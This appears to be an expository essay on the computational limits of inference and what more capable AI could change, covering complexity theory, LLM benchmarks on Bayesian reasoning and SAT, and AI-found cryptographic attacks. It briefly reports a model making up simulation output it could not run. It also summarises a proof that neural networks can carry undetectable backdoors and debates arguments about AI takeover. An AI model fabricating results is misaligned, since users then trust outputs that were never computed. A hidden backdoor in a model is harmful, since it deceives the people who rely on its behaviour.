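Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, tested whether a trained network can do better, using a distribution that is easy to sample directly. Each sample is an $n \times n$ matrix, made by taking a vector with $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ in $k$ randomly chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, and multiplying it by its transpose. But a diffusion model has to recover such a matrix from noise. When $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt{n}$ but much smaller than $n$, recovery becomes possible in principle at a signal strength of about $2k\ln(n/k)$, but theorists conjecture that fast algorithms need a strength of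 $n/2$.

Below $n/2$, a fast denoiser can do no better than output nearly zero, the average of all the possible matrices. The sampler then follows almost pure noise. When it reaches the strength at which denoising is feasible, there is no signal for the denoiser to find, so the output stays near zero. Montanari and Vu proved that some fast denoisers with nearly optimal training scores fail in this way. They also proved that, on a variant of the problem, every nearly optimal fast denoiser that satisfies a smoothness condition fails in the same way.

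In the experiment, $n$ was 350 and $k$ was 20, so the formulas put the two thresholds at about 115 and 175. Half of the target matrices were zero and half were sparse matrices of the kind described. A trained graph neural network denoised more accurately than a standard method based on eigenvectors, but it didn't get past the threshold at 175. Nearly all its samples were close to zero. The samples' distance from the target distribution was at least 0.48, and the theory predicts 0.50 for large matrices.

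The network here did better than a designed algorithm but still could not get past the predicted limit. This failure is specific to this way of using diffusion. Montanari and Vu point out that a diffusion model could instead generate the short vector and then multiply it by itself. But somebody would have to notice that the data has this structure, and finding it from data can also be hard.

### Tests of language models

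A language model's network does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) review the consequences in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* On standard assumptions, the network can't solve even some easy problems in a single pass, such as satisfiability with two variables per clause. If it first writes out $T$ steps of reasoning, it can simulate any circuit of size $T$. With polynomially many steps, it can solve the problems in P/poly, but the Karp–Lipton theorem suggests that these don't include the general 3-SAT problem.

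Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested language models on what amount to small Bayesian networks. In their ProteinWorld environment, one of eight invented protein classes determines the probabilities of eight hidden attributes, and those attributes determine the results of six possible experiments. The model receives all the probabilities and the results so far, and must state the posterior for each class. Filbry and colleagues ran 40 trials across five such worlds and measured the divergence between the correct posterior and the model's answer, which is the excess log loss.

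Five openly available models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, had to answer without reasoning first, and all of them soon diverged from the correct posterior. When they also chose which experiments to run, the probability they gave to the true class ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian. The newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability.

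With reasoning switched on, the newer models' excess loss fell almost to zero, and the larger Gemma 4 matched exact Bayesian inference throughout. In a harder version, the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and turned to simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

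The models improved because they carried out a known algorithm. Eight classes are few enough to go through one by one, so these results show that language models can do feasible Bayesian calculations but provide no evidence about infeasible ones.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities for related events are consistent. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, for almost every model and rule, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When they asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

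Language models can also supply the probabilities in a Bayesian network. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) asked models for the entries of probability tables, and the models' answers beat simple baselines for variables with up to five parents. Turning off step-by-step reasoning made little difference on this task, presumably because recalling how often one thing causes another takes less computation than working out a posterior.

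Satisfiability is closer to the source of the hardness theorems. Hazra and colleagues tested language models on about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables, many phrased as choosing a menu to suit a group of diners. Most models did well when there were few or many clauses per variable. Near the threshold of 4.27, however, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were correct only about 10% of the time. They did better on formulas with more satisfying assignments, as they would if they were partly guessing.

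DeepSeek R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did better on formulas near the threshold than the other models did on easy ones. Its reasoning resembled the search that conventional solvers use, which backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It still sometimes missed a satisfying assignment.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems. The formulas were also tiny. Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments, which a simple program can check in well under a second. Failure on such a formula reflects how well the model reasons, and solving one doesn't show that the model could handle a thousand variables.

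Accuracy can mislead here too, because a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" scores well on formulas with many clauses. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) questions whether accuracy and similar scores can measure reasoning on this task, and evaluates models on matched pairs instead.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

In 2024 Iris van Rooij, who had also argued that approximation can't make Bayesian models of the mind tractable, published a much broader claim with Olivia Guest and colleagues. They wrote that building systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and presented a proof that nobody can do it by learning from data.

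Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains and criticizes the proof of van Rooij and colleagues' "Ingenia Theorem," which states that a problem called AI-by-Learning is intractable. In this problem, an engineer can draw samples from a distribution of situations paired with human behavior, and must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance.

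The proof is a reduction from a problem that Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. The problem is to decide, given a source of labelled examples, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, with a promise that one of the two is true. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could treat the examples as situations and the labels as behavior, run the learning method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the first case would have to hold.

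Guerzhoy objects that the examples in Hirahara's problem can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample, while human behavior is a single, highly structured distribution. A learning method might work on human behavior but not on Hirahara's examples, in which case the reduction fails. If we instead require the method to work on every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions can't be learned efficiently, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

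He adds that the proof uses no facts about people. If "human behavior" were replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the same argument would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The objection is convincing, and the gap it identifies also appears in the argument from Cooper's theorem to a general limit on belief. Neither theorem establishes which problems an agent will meet. Guerzhoy says that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an argument that covers learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behavior. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like cognition can be learned.

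Another possible repair is to look for some part of human behavior that is provably hard to learn. For example, people use ciphers, and no fast learner could predict their encrypted messages without the keys. But Guerzhoy doubts that such cases are interesting, because other people can't predict those messages either. A system could be entirely human-like without predicting them, since it would only need to run the cipher with its own key.

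## What greater intelligence and more computing power would change

The limits on trained networks apply equally to a superintelligent system, one that reasons far better than any person. But such a system could have much more computing power than today's agents and could find algorithms that people have missed. How much either advantage would help depends on why a problem is hard.

### More computing power

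A thousandfold increase in computing power is about ten doublings, so it adds only ten variables to what a $2^n$ method can handle. Exact inference on grids behaves the same way. The 50-by-50 grid from the section on structure takes nearly 180 years at a billion steps a second. A machine a thousand times as fast would take about two months, but it would need about 260 years for a 60-by-60 grid.

A better algorithm can help more than a faster machine. For many years, the best proven running time for 3-SAT was about $1.31^n$, for a method that Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane published in 1998. It goes through the variables in random order, setting each to the value that a few clauses already force, or to a random value if they force none. In the hardest case, it has to guess only about 39% of the variables. With 100 variables, it needs about 39 correct guesses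 instead of 100, so it can handle formulas about 2.6 times as large as brute force can in the same time.

Here is the largest number of variables that each method could handle, ignoring constant factors:

| Steps available | $2^n$ | $1.31^n$ | $n^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 59 | 153 | 1 million |
| $10^{21}$ | 69 | 179 | 10 million |
| $10^{30}$ | 99 | 255 | 10 billion |
| $10^{120}$ | 398 | 1,023 | $10^{40}$ |

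A billion steps a second for 32 years comes to about $10^{18}$ steps. The last row uses the physicist Seth Lloyd's 2002 estimate of the maximum number of operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. A computer that performed that many operations still couldn't try every assignment for a formula with 400 variables. Industrial formulas can have far more variables and still be easy to solve, but only because of their structure.

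More computing power helps much more with problems that have polynomial-time methods. At a billion steps a second, Kunisky and Mao's method would take about 500 million years to find a planted clique of 76 people among a million. A machine a billion times as fast would need six months.

Satisfiability competitions give a rough idea of what extra hardware buys in practice. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group that develops the solver Mallob, gives results from the 2026 SAT Competition. The best single-core solver finished 276 formulas with 5,000 seconds for each. Mallob finished 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The last increase, to five times as much total processor time, therefore gained one formula. (Some of the extra time goes to waste because the cores have to coordinate, so this understates what one very fast processor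 could do.)

### Quantum computers

In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can search $2^n$ possibilities in about $2^{n/2}$ steps, which doubles the number of variables that brute force can handle. Applying the same idea to the method that guesses 39% of the variables takes about $1.14^n$ steps, so it can handle about five times as many variables as brute force on an ordinary computer.

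Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do much better than Grover's if it can only propose solutions and check them. A larger speedup has to use the structure of the problem, as Peter Shor's fast quantum algorithm for factoring does. Nobody has found enough structure of this kind in NP-hard problems, and most theorists believe quantum computers can't solve them in polynomial time.

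Inference gets a similar speedup. Guang Hao Low, Theodore Yoder and Isaac Chuang described a quantum version of rejection sampling in 2014. Where the ordinary method needs about $1/\Pr(e)$ draws for each sample it keeps, the quantum version needs a number of steps proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Pr(e)}}$$

when no variable has many parents. With the fifty coin-flip findings from the earlier sections, that replaces $10^{15}$ draws with about 34 million steps. With a hundred findings, the quantum version is back to $10^{15}$.

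Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that if a quantum computer could condition on any evidence, however improbable, without extra computation, it could solve exactly the problems in PP in polynomial time. PP includes the problem of deciding whether a posterior probability exceeds a given threshold. So even for a quantum computer, the hard step in Bayesian inference is conditioning on improbable evidence.

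### Ways around a hard question

An agent that can't compute an answer may be able to get it by observing more variables. Suppose it observes the 50 variables in the middle column of the 50-by-50 grid. The two halves then have no effect on each other, each has a treewidth of at most about 25, and exact inference takes two minutes instead of 180 years. The choice of variables matters because observing hidden causes tends to split a network into separate parts, while observing more of their shared effects, such as the findings in the QMR-DT diagnosis network, tends to make the causes depend on each other.

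Codebreakers often gather facts in this way. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives the example of a keypad on which the paint has worn off four digits. If the code uses each of them once, only 24 codes are left to try, instead of 10,000. Software can also leak information. A simple program for signing messages with a secret key does extra work for every 1 in the key, so the time it takes depends on the key.

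An agent can also intervene, either to get more evidence or to make an inference unnecessary. A doctor who can't work out which disease explains sixty findings can start a treatment and see whether the patient improves. A company can paint lines on a warehouse floor so that its robots don't have to infer where they are. But nobody can rerun the past, and no choice of experiments helps a fast agent predict a pseudorandom function.

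Sometimes the best decision is the same whatever the answer. If one antibiotic cures both of the infections a patient might have, the doctor can prescribe it without knowing which infection it is. Sometimes avoiding an error costs more than the error would. An agent that wins \$100 for choosing correctly between two options, and has no idea which is right, expects to win \$50 by guessing. Knowing the answer would add at most another \$50, so the agent shouldn't spend \$1,000 on computing it.

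Measurement and intervention can make an agent's beliefs more accurate. Choosing a robust decision or accepting an error reduces the harm an inaccurate belief causes without correcting the belief. An agent can therefore be very effective even when many of its beliefs are far from the posterior.

### Whether complexity limits the power of advanced AI

Some writers have argued that computational complexity will keep advanced AI from becoming much more powerful than people. The technologist Ramez Naam gave a well-known version of this argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could build one only $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the designers, which is about 70% of the machine's own intelligence.

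Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, breaks the general argument into steps. According to this argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, including inference in Bayesian networks, are NP-hard or worse. Such tasks are feasible only at small sizes, so even the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals do. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these steps but finds all of them questionable or false.

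Gwern objects to the first step on the grounds that hardness theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, while real agents can approximate, specialize or change the problem. For instance, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but programmers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern replies to Naam that a machine could at least copy itself, which would give it an equally intelligent successor, and that growth with diminishing returns is still growth.

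The essay's best argument is that an agent doesn't have to overcome complexity limits to win a competition, because its rivals face the same limits. It only has to be somewhat better than they are, and small advantages can accumulate. In Gwern's chess example, a program rated 3358 should score about 94% per game against the strongest human player, whose peak rating was 2882, and its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%.

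Log loss allows a more general version of this point. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from its own probabilities $r$, and a gambler divides its whole wealth among the outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities $q$. If the outcome is $x$, its wealth is multiplied by $q(x)/r(x)$, so

$$\log_2(\text{growth in wealth}) = \text{bookmaker's log loss} - \text{gambler's log loss}$$

John Kelly derived this relationship between log loss and wealth in 1956. A gambler whose log loss averages 0.01 bits per bet less than the opponent's will have about a thousand times the original wealth after 1,000 bets. Both parties' beliefs can be very far from the posterior, because only the difference between their log losses affects the gambler's wealth.

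Gwern's reply is convincing about power but less so about accurate belief. The traveling salesman problem is a favorable example because, when distances obey the usual geometric rules, a fast algorithm always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Dagum and Luby showed that no comparable guarantee is possible for posteriors unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Gwern concludes that complexity classes show, at most, that no agent is omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Cryptography is a clear exception, because banks and governments rely on particular problems being hard to solve.

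### Limits that come from noise

Other skeptics also think limits on prediction will restrict advanced AI, but for reasons that have little to do with computation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. According to a podcast summary from the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor's skepticism began with research on AI's limited ability to predict social outcomes, in which he and Narayanan found serious methodological errors in models said to predict civil wars. This is evidence about data and research practice, and it doesn't show that the answers were in the data but took too long to compute.

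Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that better reasoning helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare this to weather forecasting, where complex models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead but lose their advantage at longer ranges. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. They say executives should score much higher than this if raw reasoning ability were the key to long-term strategy.

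Forecasting a chaotic system resembles exponential search in that large increases in resources bring only small gains. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ten doublings, or twenty days. But here the limit comes from the evidence. Once small errors have grown, the measurements no longer determine the outcome, so even the exact posterior is spread over many possibilities. An agent with unlimited computation and the same measurements would be just as uncertain.

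One of Barak and Edelman's claims does concern how much computation is needed. They note that a system that learns by trial and error may get a useful signal only if it avoids every dead end. If each step has a 10% chance of a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps. Rejection sampling has the same difficulty with rare evidence, and a better algorithm might avoid it.

Nobody knows how much of today's unpredictability is noise, which weakens the argument from noise. Some of that unpredictability may come from patterns that no current method can detect. Weather forecasts have improved greatly with better data and more computing, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge. A plateau in what people can predict is evidence of missing information only if a much better reasoner would plateau at the same level.

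Even if the noise is real, it affects both sides of a competition. Barak and Edelman compare an AI with people who have AI tools, and expect little difference between them in long-term planning. But even a small difference can matter. Under Kelly's formula, a very small advantage in prediction can become decisive if an agent can use it thousands of times, though it helps little in a decision that comes up once.

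### When someone wants the question to be hard

Encryption differs from most inference problems in that someone is deliberately making the answer hard to find. It lets a party with less computing power easily create problems that a party with more can't solve. Each additional bit in a secret key requires one more coin flip from its owner and doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. An attacker with a million times more computing power loses that advantage if the owner adds 20 bits.

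Quantum search takes fewer steps than classical search, but the number still grows exponentially with key length. Finding a 128-bit key would take about $2^{64}$ steps, or nearly 600 years at a billion steps a second. A thousand quantum computers would be only about 32 times faster than one, because the speedup grows with the square root of their number. A 256-bit key would take $2^{128}$ steps.

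However, the weaker party has to use the encryption correctly. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has gotten around strong ciphers, including intercepting computers in the mail to add hardware bugs, demanding keys through legal orders, and weakening software in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes a security expert who says attackers "very rarely attack the cryptography itself" and go after the way people have implemented it. A superintelligent system might be very good at finding implementation mistakes, so the mathematical limit protects only secrets that don't leak in some other way.

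Stronger parties can also use cryptography against weaker ones. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that whoever trains a neural network can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden way to change the network's answers, and that no efficient test of those answers can detect it. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A buyer could test such a network for years and still have no accurate belief about how it will behave when someone uses the backdoor.

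In some games, greater intelligence gives no advantage even though no hard computation is involved. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move by rolling a die wins as often as they lose against any opponent, however intelligent. The opponent correctly assigns each move a probability of one third but gains nothing from doing so.

### Algorithms found by AI systems

A superintelligent system would help inference most by discovering fast algorithms for problems that people think are hard. AI systems had begun to find new algorithms by late 2026, but the independently confirmed ones mostly improved methods for problems that remain hard.

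Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, used language models to rewrite satisfiability solvers. One model planned changes, another edited the code, and the system tested each version on formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition. Automatic checks discarded versions that crashed or gave invalid proofs. In tests that Yu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, the best version after about 70 rounds solved 347 of the 2025 competition's formulas, compared with 334 for that year's winner.

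That is a gain of about 4%, and nobody has shown that the program scales better on hard formulas. AutoSAT, a system by Sun and colleagues that uses language models to improve a solver's rules of thumb, beat Kissat, a leading solver, on only four of 19 sets of formulas.

Attacks on ciphers test hardness assumptions more directly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the AI company Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based digital signature scheme. The model worked for 60 hours, which cost about \$100,000, and used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in more than two years of review. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that the attack cut the scheme's strength by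 about half, so HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as before.

Other people could check this result. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack took under four hours on a 96-core server to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK meant as a challenge. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after Anthropic's report.

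The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. A factor of 800 is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits, and the attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. Coin Insider reports that the model took about a week to find the attack and two researchers spent nearly a month verifying it.

In November 2026 Anthropic claimed, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than any earlier method for very large keys, but much slower for the key sizes in use.

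The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published an initial assessment the same day. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the panel found that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

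An invented example shows how an algorithm can be better in theory and useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes $2^n$ steps and a new one takes

$$2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$$

steps. For $n = 256$, the logarithm is 8, so the new method takes $2^{512}$ steps and the old one $2^{256}$. The new method is faster only when $n$ is above about 1,000. For $n = 4{,}096$, it takes $2^{1728}$ steps instead of $2^{4096}$, which is an enormous improvement but still hopeless.

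The panel expects others to improve the attack. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern that makes keys shorter. It says three other papers it released at the same time raise its confidence in unstructured lattices. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stresses that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems built on it. A single failed candidate matters even less to the argument that some streams are unpredictable, because that argument needs only one secure one-way function of any kind.

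IT-Administrator also mentions in passing that OpenAI, another AI company, has refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and that new attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers build on this result. If such a proof exists and is correct, it would be far more important for inference than the attacks on ciphers. It would mean that for every $c > 1$, however close to 1, some algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in about $c^n$ steps. With $c = 1.01$, the feasible number of variables would be about 70 times what brute force allows, if the constant factors were small. The lower bound on inference time in terms of treewidth would no longer be established, because it assumes the hypothesis.

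The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby would still hold, since they rely only on weaker assumptions such as P ≠ NP. But a one-sentence report in a trade magazine is weak evidence for such a major result, so it is best to treat the hypothesis as open until other theorists have confirmed a proof.

Published successes also give a biased picture of what AI systems can do. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, has asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, according to Coin Insider. If strong models have spent years of computing time on a cipher without weakening it, that is evidence for its security, but outsiders can't use that evidence unless they know about the attempts.

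### Whether more capable systems have more accurate beliefs

An agent with more computing power can always run a weaker agent's method and use the extra time to look for improvements. If it tests them on enough past questions and adopts only those that reduce its log loss, we should expect it to be at least as accurate on similar future questions. It may still do worse on a particular question, as in the license plate example.

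How much an agent can improve depends on the mix of questions it faces. Suppose it faces 100 yes/no questions and starts with a probability of one half for each, for a total loss of 100 bits. The answers to 70 follow from its data by methods that a good reasoner could discover. Another 20 depend on coins the agent hasn't seen, and 10 are about bits of a secure keystream. A very intelligent agent could reduce its loss to 30 bits by thinking, but to reduce it further, it would have to look at the coins or obtain the key. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between fields such as chemistry and politics.

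Collecting more data can also widen the gap between an agent's beliefs and its own posterior. A fast agent that assigns probability one half to every keystream bit starts with no excess log loss. Once the data determine the key, its excess is 1 bit per symbol, although its predictions are no worse than before. A system with excellent sensors could be in this position on many questions, with data that determine the answers but no feasible way to compute them.

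The mix of questions an AI faces may also change as people respond to it. If people know that it can infer their plans from their purchases and messages, they have a reason to encrypt the messages and randomize the purchases. The AI's beliefs about people with something to hide might then stop improving, though its beliefs about molecules would continue to improve.
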